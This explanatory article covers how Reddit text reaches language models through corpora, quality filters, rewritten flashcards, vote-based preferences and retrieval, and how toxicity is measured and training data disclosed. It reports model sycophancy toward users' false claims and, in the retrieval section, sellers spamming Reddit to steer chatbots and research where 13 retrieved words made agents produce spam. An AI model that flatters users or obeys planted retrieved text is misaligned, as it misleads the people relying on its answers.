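# What Reddit and Other Public Web Text Contribute to Harmful Behaviour in Language Models: Training-Data Provenance and Data Cards

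## What are training corpora, provenance and data cards, and what counts as harmful behaviour?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, after learning from a very large body of existing writing. Developers call that body of writing a training corpus, and much of it comes from the public web. Some developers have used Reddit, an American discussion site divided into topical communities called subreddits, to build these corpora. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and other developers have trained models on Reddit conversations themselves. Public forums contain much useful writing, but also insults, slurs, stereotypes and confident falsehoods, all of which language models sometimes produce. Researchers have spent years trying to work out how far the forum text explains the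 models' behaviour.

### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. For example, a recipe might read "add two cups of flour and a pinch of", with "salt" as the next token. The model's error on that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave "salt", so a probability of 0.05 gives an error of about 3.0, and a probability of 0.6 gives an error of about 0.5. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this across the whole corpus. A model that has only been through pretraining is called a base model.

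That error does not depend on whether a sentence is true or fair. Suppose the corpus contains many threads in which somebody writes "people from that town are all thieves". A model that predicts those threads well must give "thieves" a high probability after "people from that town are all", and when a user later types those words, the model will often finish the sentence the same way. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make a more general point in *The Persona Selection Model*, which is that a model has to simulate the people in a web forum discussion, with their goals, writing styles and dispositions, to continue it accurately. Some of those people are bullies, while others are patient and kind. The same model can write either kind of person, and which one it writes depends heavily on the text it has to continue.

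The public rarely uses a base model. Before release, developers post-train the model, using example answers, preferences or rewards to make helpful, accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic think of this as selecting and refining one character out of the many that the model learned to write during pretraining, though they are unsure how complete that account is. If they are roughly right, pretraining text still affects the finished assistant, because the assistant's character came from it. But post-training also influences behaviour, so a rude reply from a chatbot is weak evidence about the pretraining corpus.

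### Provenance and data cards

Provenance is the record of where training text came from and what developers did to it before it entered the corpus. For a page in WebText, a full record would include the page's address, the Reddit post that linked to it, the subreddit, and the post's karma (Reddit's score, roughly upvotes minus downvotes). Such records are often missing. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had the WebText documents but not their addresses. They could identify the subreddits behind some of them only by finding the same documents in OpenWebText, a public replica that lists its addresses. At least 2.3 million of WebText's roughly 8 million documents are also in OpenWebText.

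A data card is a structured summary of a dataset's sources, collection, processing, intended uses and known problems. Datasheets and dataset cards serve the same purpose.

### Which behaviour counts as harmful

Researchers have measured toxic language more than any other harm. Toxic language includes hate speech, which attacks people for a protected characteristic such as race or religion, but also text that is merely rude or disrespectful, such as swearing at a referee. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the standard toxicity classifier. They found that some measure toxicity and then draw conclusions about hate speech without acknowledging the difference.

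Language can stereotype groups or treat them unequally while remaining polite. Lecture notes from Stanford give an example from C4, a large filtered web corpus, where 73.2% of the sentiment around the word "Jewish" was positive, compared with 65.7% around "Arab". A model can pick up that difference even if no single sentence contains an insult. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured stereotyping in model output in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*. They used about 3,460 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and had another language model judge whether each response endorsed the stereotype. Ordinary assistants did so 4.9% of the time under neutral instructions and 26.6% of the time when the instructions pushed for bias against a named group.

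The remaining harm is agreement with offensive or false claims. A model can insult a group without using rude words, by agreeing with someone who just insulted it. *Just Say No* (2021) found that in 2,000 Reddit threads, 42% of human replies agreed with toxic comments, while 13% agreed with safe ones. DialoGPT, a dialogue model, was twice as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones.

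*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement as a model agreeing with a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, when it answers a neutral version of the question correctly. If the model gets the neutral version wrong too, the error may be ignorance. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) adds less obvious forms of sycophancy, including building on a false premise buried in a question and approving a moral stance in order to please.

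The corpus is only one possible cause of sycophancy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that when users stated false beliefs, models given extra training in warmth had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the originals, so post-training alone can produce sycophancy. Commercial pressure may also contribute. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that the 11 models it tested affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, and warned that developers who optimise for users' approval can amplify sycophancy.

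### How researchers measure toxicity

Nobody can read eight million documents, so researchers use a classifier, a model that scores text automatically. The usual choice since 2017 has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave a discussion. The service estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Researchers commonly treat text that scores 0.5 or more as toxic.

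A model's output varies from one run to the next, so Gehman and colleagues scored many outputs for each prompt. They prompted each model with the first half of a sentence from a web page, sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, and scored each one. They reported expected maximum toxicity, which is the average across all prompts of the highest of the 25 scores. They also reported toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores 0.5 or more.

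In an invented example, a model continues the prompt "My new neighbour turned out to be" 25 times. Twenty-two continuations ("a retired nurse", "very fond of jazz") score 0.05 each, and the other three score 0.41, 0.58 and 0.83. The maximum is 0.83, and the prompt counts towards the toxicity probability because at least one score reached 0.5. Yet the mean score is only 0.12, and only two of the 25 continuations (8%) are toxic. If the test had three more prompts, with highest scores of 0.12, 0.34 and 0.47, the model's expected maximum toxicity would be 0.44 and its toxicity probability 0.25.

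Both figures describe the worst of 25 tries. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations reaches a toxicity score of 0.5, not the share of its output that was toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance *p* of reaching 0.5, the chance of at least one in 25 would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^25, which is 0.48 when *p* is about 2.6%. Real prompts differ in how often they lead to toxic output, so the true average rate is higher than that. The expected maximum also rises with the number of samples. With no prompt, GPT-2's was 0.44 over 25 samples and 0.65 over 100.

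Scores of this kind can differ widely between a base model and its assistant. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. On non-toxic prompts, the "toxicity probability" was 20.3% for the base model and 2.6% for the post-trained one; on toxic prompts, it was 98.8% and 62.8%. They describe this measure as an average score, but it can't be one, because 98.8% is higher than the expected maximum of 0.84 in the same row of their table. The gap between the two versions is still informative, but the percentages can't safely be compared with GPT-2's 0.48.

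Later training can also undo the improvement. Kini and colleagues compared assistants before and after developers trained them further to write out their reasoning. On toxic prompts, average toxicity was 17.7% for the ordinary assistants and 41.9% for models that had learned from worked examples of reasoning. Explicitly instructing the latter to avoid toxic content lowered their average only to 40.9%.

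### What toxicity classifiers get wrong

The classifier's faults affect all these numbers, and the best known is that it responds to words more than to meaning. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, ran pairs of equivalent sentences through Perspective. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in African American English and is not offensive there, scored 95%. They also trained a classifier on a widely used set of labelled tweets, and it marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9% for tweets in white-aligned English. Part of the problem comes from the people who label the training examples, who rated tweets offensive less often when Sap and colleagues told them the tweets' likely dialect.

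Only some rude words mislead classifiers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), a review with two authors from an online safety company, discusses HateCheck, a test suite that pairs hateful and harmless sentences containing the same word. One of the harmless sentences is "We fought hard for queer rights." Four classifiers correctly labelled only about 18% to 40% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs like this one, but almost all of those with harmless swearing. This is probably because training data contains plenty of friendly swearing and very little friendly use of slurs.

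Classifiers also miss harmful text, and this error matters just as much. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate, which depends on background knowledge. Perspective also scores each text without the surrounding conversation, so a reply such as "exactly, every one of them" looks harmless even if it agrees with a hateful comment. On forum text, a classifier may therefore overcount slang and in-group banter while undercounting polite bigotry, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

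Researchers also disagree about what a score means. Gehman and colleagues treat it as a probability, because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to behave like one. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw made the adjustment on a sample that was half toxic, which no real corpus is. This matters because if a score of 0.5 means even odds in a half-toxic sample, then by Bayes' rule it means odds of about 3 to 97 in a corpus where 3% of documents are toxic. The scores are therefore safer for comparing texts than for counting toxic ones. They are still informative. Gehman and colleagues checked 100 web documents by hand and agreed with the classifier on 88%, though agreement fell to 80% for text that GPT-2 had written.

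Comparisons across years are even less reliable, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier, sometimes without announcing it. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* for their paper *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The published dataset had 21,744 toxic prompts, but 11,676 counted as toxic under the new scores. Nobody will be able to repeat this test after 31 December 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

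### Three claims and the evidence each needs

Discussions of Reddit and harmful output often treat three claims as one: that a corpus contains harmful text, that such text changes a model's behaviour, and that a particular source caused a particular output.

Researchers need to audit a corpus to show that it contains harmful text. This requires the corpus or a good replica, a way of scoring the text, and people to check a sample of the scores. Gehman and colleagues did this for WebText and OpenWebText and found that a few per cent of the documents scored as toxic. Researchers also need to know the text's provenance to draw conclusions about Reddit in particular. Even a thorough audit does not show what a model learned from the text.

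Researchers need an experiment to show that harmful training text changes a model's behaviour. The cleanest is an ablation, in which they train otherwise similar models with and without one ingredient and compare them. Continued pretraining takes less compute, because researchers start with an existing model and train it further on a chosen set of text. Gehman and colleagues did this with GPT-2, training one copy on toxic documents and another on non-toxic documents. Comparing finished models trained on different corpora is less informative because too much else varies. GPT-1, OpenAI's earlier model, was trained on books rather than on pages linked on Reddit, and its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.60, higher than GPT-2's. Gehman and colleagues point to the high toxicity of the books corpus, so the difference doesn't show that training on Reddit-linked pages makes a model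 less toxic.

The claim that one source caused one output is much harder to support, because it depends on whether the model would still have written the sentence if that source had been missing from the corpus. Finding the same sentence in a Reddit thread is not enough to show this, since the phrase may also occur on many other pages, and the prompt and random sampling also affect the output. The direct test is to retrain the model without the source, which is rarely affordable for a large model. Researchers therefore use training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much individual training examples contributed to an output or a behaviour. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used one of them, influence functions, to steer further training on OpenWebText away from toxicity, and cut expected maximum toxicity by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9. That is good evidence that the estimates identify text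 that matters in bulk, but it is far from showing that they can trace a single insult to a single thread.

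## How does Reddit text get into a language model?

Developers can include Reddit comments in a corpus word for word. They have also used Reddit votes to choose which pages from other sites go into a corpus, and which of two answers an assistant learns to prefer. Two developers who both used Reddit may therefore have trained their models on very different text, and one of those models may not have been trained on any Reddit comments.

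### Votes that choose links

For GPT-2, OpenAI needed about 40 gigabytes of decent writing. Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, was easily large enough, but its quality was unreliable, and picking pages by hand would have been expensive. OpenAI instead used pages that Reddit users had linked to. According to the documentation for OpenWebText2, a later corpus built the same way, OpenAI collected the address of every page linked in a Reddit submission (the post that opens a thread) up to December 2017, provided the submission had at least 3 karma. It then removed duplicates and Wikipedia pages, which it already had in another dataset, and cleaned the rest with rules it never published.

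The text in WebText therefore comes mostly from newspapers, blogs and other sites outside Reddit. It includes articles that Reddit users linked to, but not their comments on those articles. The threshold for inclusion was also low. Reddit gives each new submission one point automatically, so a link needed only two more upvotes than downvotes. Those votes could come from any subreddit, so a page that only a small, hostile community liked could qualify.

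OpenAI released neither the corpus nor the code, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built a public replica, OpenWebText. They removed near-duplicates by comparing short runs of text, dropped pages of fewer than 128 tokens, and ended up with 8,013,769 documents. OpenWebText2 extends past December 2017 and includes other languages. Its raw version also keeps the Reddit submission details with each page, so a researcher can look up where the recommendation came from.

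### Posts and comments as training text

Other corpora contain the posts and comments themselves. One of the best documented is Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, took about 378 million submissions and comments, dating from December 2005 to March 2023, from Pushshift, a third-party archive of Reddit. They report the total as 80 billion tokens in the paper's text and 89 billion in its summary table. Because comments are short, Reddit supplies about one in twelve of Dolma's documents but only 2.9% of its tokens, even by the larger count.

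A Reddit thread is a tree of replies, so dataset builders must decide how to convert it into the linear text of a training document. Soldaini and colleagues tested three methods on small models: whole threads as single documents, comments from one thread joined into a dialogue, and every submission and comment as its own document. Separate documents gave the best benchmark results. The researchers suspect that the artificial formatting of joined threads hurt performance, but left that question for later work. Dolma therefore stores submissions and comments separately, and a model trained on it sees replies without the remarks that prompted them. This may make it harder for the model to learn DialoGPT's tendency to agree with offensive remarks, though the experiment did not measure that.

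An invented comment from a home-repair subreddit can illustrate Dolma's filters. Someone asks why a radiator is cold at the top. A user replies with 640 characters on how to let the air out, ending with "Anyone who pays a plumber for this is a moron." The reply has nine upvotes and two downvotes.

| Dolma's rule | What happens to the comment |
|---|---|
| A language classifier gives the text a score of at least 0.5 for English | It passes |
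| A comment has at least 500 characters (a submission needs 400) and no more than 40,000 | It passes, with 640 |
| Karma is at least 3 | It passes, with 7 |
| The author has not deleted it or marked it "over 18", and moderators have not removed it | It passes |
| The subreddit is not on a list of 26,123 that are banned or "not safe for work" | It passes |
| Two classifiers, one for hate and one for "not safe for work" content, score each sentence, and sentences above a threshold go | The last sentence may go, but the advice stays |
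| The text contains no email address, phone number or IP address | It passes, but a plumber's phone number would have removed the whole comment |
| No identical document is already in the corpus | It passes, unless users have pasted it elsewhere |

These rules favour comments that are long and at least mildly popular, whether or not they are kind or correct. Suppose another user warns, "Turn the heating off first or you'll scald yourself", and gets 300 upvotes. Dolma would exclude the warning because it is far too short, but include the advice. A 900-character comment with a karma of 3, arguing politely that people of some nationality make dishonest plumbers, would pass the first five rules. Only the classifiers could then remove it, and toxicity classifiers often miss polite bigotry.

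The vote rule probably removes some hostility. Soldaini and colleagues chose it partly because WebText had used votes, and partly because earlier research linked low scores to comments deep in a thread and to emotionally charged arguments. But the votes come from each subreddit's own readers, so an insult that most of them enjoyed will have a good score.

### Reddit as a standard for other web pages

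Developers have also used Reddit to choose which of billions of other web pages to keep, using a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by their similarity to chosen examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes how OpenAI trained one for GPT-3 to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from raw Common Crawl. OpenAI kept mostly high-scoring pages and some lower-scoring ones, and tuned the selection to match the spread of scores in WebText. Reddit votes from 2017 and earlier therefore influenced the selection of pages that no Reddit user had linked to.

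*DataComp-LM* (2024), a project known as DCLM, used different examples of good text. Some came from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations, and others from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers. Karma mattered here too, because the Reddit examples were questions with their top-scoring answers, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). DCLM trained its classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them these good examples and half random web pages. It then scored its whole collection of web pages and kept the top 10%.

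To test the recipe, the DCLM researchers trained models with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on differently filtered text and scored them on 22 tasks. Filtering with the new examples, which combined Reddit users' explanations with synthetic answers, gave the highest score, 41.0. A mixture like GPT-3's gave 37.5, Wikipedia alone 35.7, and OpenWebText2 alone, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, 34.7. The comparison does not separate the explanations from the synthetic answers, so it can't show how much of the gain came from Reddit. The score also fell when the filter kept more of the web, to 39.8 with the top 15% of pages and 38.7 with the top 20%.

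A classifier like this rewards a way of writing as well as good content. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) found that the words that raise its score most include "Why", "Answer:", "ELI5" (the subreddit's nickname) and "Edit:", which Reddit users put before later additions to a comment. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) repeated the set-up and found that many of the pages the classifier gave a 0% chance of being high quality were well written and informative. The bad examples used to train it were ordinary web pages, including good ones, so it may have learned to give low scores to news articles and other text that isn't in question-and-answer form.

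None of this measures hostility directly. Patient explanations are rarely abusive, so a filter that favours them may remove some abuse, but people can also explain a prejudice patiently. The DCLM paper lists safety and fairness among the areas where the project needs to expand.

Other developers have since adopted the approach. *GneissWeb* (2025) used DCLM's classifier alongside one of its own. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the Allen Institute's models of the same name. Their developers trained a new classifier on the same two kinds of example, plus two collections of chatbot conversations. They sorted web pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 quality levels, and repeated the best pages in the training data. In one example from the paper, they discard the bottom 40% and use the top 5% seven times.

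Web pages make up 76.1% of the tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix, which has no separate Reddit source. During pretraining, Reddit most clearly influences the model through the classifier, and an audit that counted Reddit comments in the mix would not detect that influence.

### Posts rewritten by another model

Reddit does appear in the next stage of Olmo 3's training, called midtraining, which is shorter and continues pretraining on more carefully chosen text. Of the 100 billion midtraining tokens, 5.9 billion come from "Reddit To Flashcards", a set of multiple-choice questions that another language model generated from Reddit threads.

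In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) started from the same Pushshift archive as Dolma and joined each submission to its highest-scoring direct reply. They removed deleted and adult material, posts from the 26,123 listed subreddits, posts with images or video, and posts by likely bots. They then searched the rest with queries adapted from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that researchers use to compare language models. They kept 151 subreddits, each of which had supplied at least 20 different results for one MMLU subject or at least 100 results overall. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then turned each pair into academic questions in one of seven formats, with instructions not to mention the original text. This produced 9.9 billion tokens.

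Suppose somebody asks why sunsets are red, and the top reply begins "because blue light scatters more, you idiot". GPT-4o mini might rewrite this as "Which colour of light does air scatter more strongly?", with four options and the answer. This removes the insult and the reply's personal voice, but a factual mistake is more likely to survive. If the reply had attributed the colour to reflection from the sea, the question might give that as the correct answer, unless GPT-4o mini corrected the error. Shi and colleagues mention no separate step for checking answers.

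Rewriting improved scores on multiple-choice tests. Shi and colleagues continued pretraining a seven-billion-parameter model on half web text and half Reddit text, once with the original posts and once with posts rewritten as questions. MMLU accuracy was 66% with the questions and 62% with the original posts, and the average on nine other multiple-choice tests was 76% and 74%, respectively. Ettinger and colleagues compared a mix of web text and flashcards with web text alone. The flashcards raised the MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 22.4 to 21.2. The question formats imitate MMLU's, so part of the gain may come from practice with that kind of question. Neither comparison measured toxic or biased output.

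Rewriting also makes provenance harder to trace. GPT-4o mini wrote each flashcard from a Reddit user's content, so a search for the flashcard's exact wording would probably not find the original thread.

### Votes as preference labels

In post-training, developers often show a model pairs of answers and train it towards the better one. They usually pay people to choose, but Reddit users have already compared millions of replies by voting on them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs two comments on the same post and treats the one with more karma as the better answer, but only if it was posted later, because older comments have had more time to collect votes.

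Developers commonly use such pairs to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a number called a reward. If answers A and B have rewards *a* and *b*, the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). For example, rewards of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance that people will prefer A. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the votes. The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that earn high rewards.

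The assistant learns this way what voters liked, which could be accuracy, but also humour, confidence or agreement with the subreddit's opinions. It need not learn to repeat any particular comment.

### Licensed access

Most of these methods need a copy of Reddit, and copies have become harder to get. Dolma and FlexOlmo both use Pushshift data that ends in March 2023. Shi and colleagues cite Reddit as an example of a once-open source that is now closed, because it changed its policy that year and outsiders can no longer download the data without restriction.

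Reddit now sells access to its text and made agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024. In July 2026, Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) reported that Reddit was debating whether to renew the $60 million Google deal because Google's AI answers were taking away visitors. Investors had hoped for more such deals. When Reddit announced none in its next earnings report, its shares fell by 21%, their worst fall ever, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026).

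Data licensing is still a small part of Reddit's business. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $895 million, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). Advertising brought in $847 million of that, according to Rijo's *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (2026). That leaves about $48 million for data licensing and everything else Reddit sells.

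Reddit is also closing the unpaid route. *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026) reports that Reddit planned to start testing a login requirement for viewing its pages in the last quarter of 2026, partly to keep AI companies from scraping them. If the requirement becomes permanent, companies with a licence will have recent posts while outside researchers study an archive from 2023, and audits of that archive will be less and less informative about new models.

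A licence also does not show how the buyer uses the posts. The buyer could add them to a training corpus, or it could leave the model unchanged and look them up when a user asks a question.

### Training and retrieval

Retrieval means looking text up at answer time. The system searches for relevant pages and adds passages from them to the prompt for the model to use in its answer. This does not change the model. If Reddit deletes a thread, the system can stop using it once its search index is updated, but anything the model learned from that thread in training stays until the developer retrains it.

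The best-known case of bad AI advice linked to Reddit probably came from retrieval rather than training data. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off. The advice closely matched a joke that a Reddit user had posted eleven years earlier. AI Overviews draw on search results, so the system most likely retrieved the joke and the model presented it as real advice. This could have happened even if the model's training corpus had contained no Reddit text.

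Marketers now try to exploit retrieval. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, sellers of peptides and hormone treatments had been secretly spamming it to influence chatbots' answers. The moderators responded by banning new posts on both subjects. Later the same month, Koebler covered research in which 13 words of retrieved text, on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia, were enough to make AI agents produce spam fairly consistently.

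These cases are good evidence that chatbots rely too readily on retrieved threads, but they don't show what a model learned from Reddit in training. Asking the same question several times with search switched off is a simple way to tell the two apart. If the bad advice disappears, retrieval was probably responsible. If it persists, it came from the model itself, though not necessarily from Reddit. The test will become harder to interpret if developers collect the spam for their next training corpus, because a model could then repeat the sellers' claims without searching.

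## What do data cards and legal disclosures reveal about training text?

Switching search off can show that bad advice came from the model itself, but not which text the model learned it from. To identify that text, outsiders depend on what the developer has disclosed about the corpus. Some developers voluntarily publish a data card or a similar document. The European Union has required a summary of training content for new general-purpose models since August 2025, and California has required one for most generative AI systems since January 2026. These documents range from token counts for every source to a page of about 260 words that names no source.

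### From data statements to Data Cards

Researchers began to propose standard documentation for datasets in 2018. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) proposed that each language dataset come with a description of who wrote the text, what variety of the language they used, what setting they wrote in, and who labelled it. They worried that a system trained on one group's language would fail for other groups without anyone knowing why. Such a statement is hard to write for Reddit, because a developer who downloads a comment usually learns little about its writer beyond a username.

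Gebru and colleagues circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in the same year. They took the idea from the electronics industry, where manufacturers document each component. As the Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training DataBrief* summarises it, a datasheet covers a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The dataset's creators answer questions under each heading. One question on composition is whether any data might be offensive, insulting or threatening to a reader.

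*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) covers a trained model's intended uses, its test results for different groups of people and, more briefly, its training data. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that some training data would be proprietary, but wanted developers to disclose at least basic facts about the groups represented in it. Developers of closed models now rarely disclose even these facts.

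In Google's 2022 version, *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson arranged the information in layers of increasing detail, so that a manager and an engineer could use the same document. The top layer has simple facts such as the dataset's size, and technical detail comes below it. The deepest layer covers the human decisions and assumptions that shaped the dataset, which nobody can recover from the data alone.

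Suppose a developer builds a corpus of 40 million Reddit comments, about 3 billion tokens. A full data card would give the reason for building it, the archive the comments came from, the dates they cover, and the licence or terms under which the developer holds them. It would list the number of tokens from each subreddit and describe every processing step in order, including the karma threshold, the name and version of each classifier, and the share of comments each step removed. It would also give the share of the remaining text that is toxic, the known gaps (such as having little Spanish text), the uses the developer considers unsuitable, and a contact for errors and deletions.

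Dodge and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, sorted information about a web corpus into three levels. The first is metadata, which covers where the text came from and when people wrote it. The second describes the included text, such as how much of it a machine wrote and how it portrays different groups. The third describes the text that filters removed and whose writing it was. Developers can easily neglect this last level because the removed text is gone by the time anyone reads the card. Dodge and colleagues studied C4, where a blocklist of rude words had removed a disproportionate amount of writing by and about minorities.

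The same problem arises with a toxicity figure. If 1% of a Reddit corpus scores as toxic, its users may have written unusually little toxic text, or a filter may have removed a third of what they wrote. Readers can tell which only if they have a record of what was excluded.

### Three documents compared

A reader who wants to learn about Reddit from a data card or legal disclosure needs to know how much Reddit text the developer used, which subreddits it came from, which filters the developer applied, and what share of the text was toxic. GPT-2's model card, the datasheet for Dolma, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) are useful to compare. The first two were voluntary, while OpenAI wrote the third to comply with EU law. The third is also among the most recent training-data documents for a closed frontier model.

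| | GPT-2's model card (2019) | Dolma's datasheet and paper (2024) | OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of Reddit text | No posts or comments, only pages from 45 million links that users had posted | About 378 million submissions and comments; 80 or 89 billion tokens | No figure for any source; more than 10 trillion tokens of text overall |
| Subreddits | All except an unpublished blocklist | All except 26,123 listed ones | No mention of Reddit |
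| Filters | The blocklist, described as covering sexually explicit and otherwise offensive subreddits | Each rule, with its threshold | Filtering "for quality and safety" |
| Toxic share | None given | Readers can measure it, because the corpus is public | None given |

GPT-2's card mentions a blocklist of subreddits whose links should not have counted under WebText's vote rule, however many upvotes they had. OpenAI didn't publish the names, so nobody can check from the card how many hostile subreddits the list missed. With the card, OpenAI released a list of the 1,000 most common domains in WebText and how often each occurred. The top 15 include The New York Times and the BBC, but also eBay and Pastebin, a site where people paste text anonymously.

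Dolma's documentation is far better. Soldaini and colleagues listed the subreddits they left out, but a reader who wants to know how much text came from r/relationships, for example, has to count it in the data. Readers can do this because Dolma's text is public, which matters more than anything in the datasheet.

The summary for GPT-6 Astra answers none of the four questions. It gives the size of the text only as the top band on the form, "more than 10 trillion tokens". Dolma's whole Reddit collection would make up less than 1% of that, so OpenAI could have ticked the same box with or without it. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI listed types of site instead. The closest entry to Reddit is "community and general-interest sites".

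The licensing entry is just as hard to interpret. OpenAI has had an agreement with Reddit since 2024. On the form's question about commercial licences for training data, OpenAI ticked "other" instead of "yes" or "no" and explained that its partnerships may include rights to display content in its products, access to non-public material, or both. A reader can't tell from this whether OpenAI trained the model on Reddit posts, lets ChatGPT retrieve them through search, or both.

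OpenAI used other models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, to generate some of the training text for GPT-6 Astra. If those models had learned from Reddit, its influence could reach GPT-6 Astra even if the corpus contained no Reddit posts, much as it did through the flashcards in Olmo 3. To check this, a reader would have to look up the older models' summaries, but two versions of GPT-5.6 don't seem to have any.

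The comparison with Dolma is a little unfair to OpenAI. Dolma was made for other people to use, so good documentation was part of the product, while OpenAI was filling in a form designed mainly for people with legal claims. Comparing OpenAI with its own earlier disclosure is more informative. In 2019 it published 1,000 domain names with their frequencies, but in 2026 it named no domains when answering a question about them.

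Voluntary cards are often incomplete. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) analysed 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every section that the site's community recommends, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. The section on considerations for using the data, which covers biases and limitations, made up only 2.1% of the cards' text, compared with 36.2% for the general description and 33.6% for the data's structure.

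A short section can still be informative, since a toxicity figure takes only one line, and a long section may be wrong. But a section that makes up 2.1% of a card has little room to explain how anyone measured a bias. Popular datasets have better cards, possibly because good documentation attracts users or because well-funded teams produce both better datasets and better cards.

### California's disclosure law

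California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), enacted in September 2024, requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians (*Civil Code section 3111*). The first deadline was 1 January 2026, and the law covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that the law has no exemption for small companies or open-weight models but exempts some security, aviation and military systems.

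The law lists twelve topics for disclosure. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of OpenAI's systems in one document, and the table compares its contents with that list.

| Topic in the law | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from third-party partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers; no names |
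| How the data serves the system's purpose | It helps the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Intellectual property or public domain | Some data may be under copyright, and some is in the public domain |
| Bought or licensed data | Data that OpenAI partners with third parties to access |
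| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing, with the purpose | A variety of techniques, to improve performance and accuracy |
| Period of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| Date of first use | 2021 |
| Synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI addressed every topic but disclosed nothing that would help someone studying Reddit. The dates are also confusing. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 by 2019, so "2021" presumably refers only to systems that the law covers. In its EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dated the start of crawled-data collection to about March 2013, five years earlier than the California date and before OpenAI existed. The earlier date may reflect old pages in an archive, but OpenAI doesn't explain it in either document.

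Other developers took a similar approach. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) described the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as general, staying close to the law's phrase "high-level summary" and leaving out details of particular datasets. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expected many other developers to model their disclosures on these two. According to Popular AI, xAI also described its data in broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material.

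California could demand more detail, but its disclosure law doesn't define how much is enough and has no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative analysis expected the law to be enforced through the state's general unfair competition law, and that the state's justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance.

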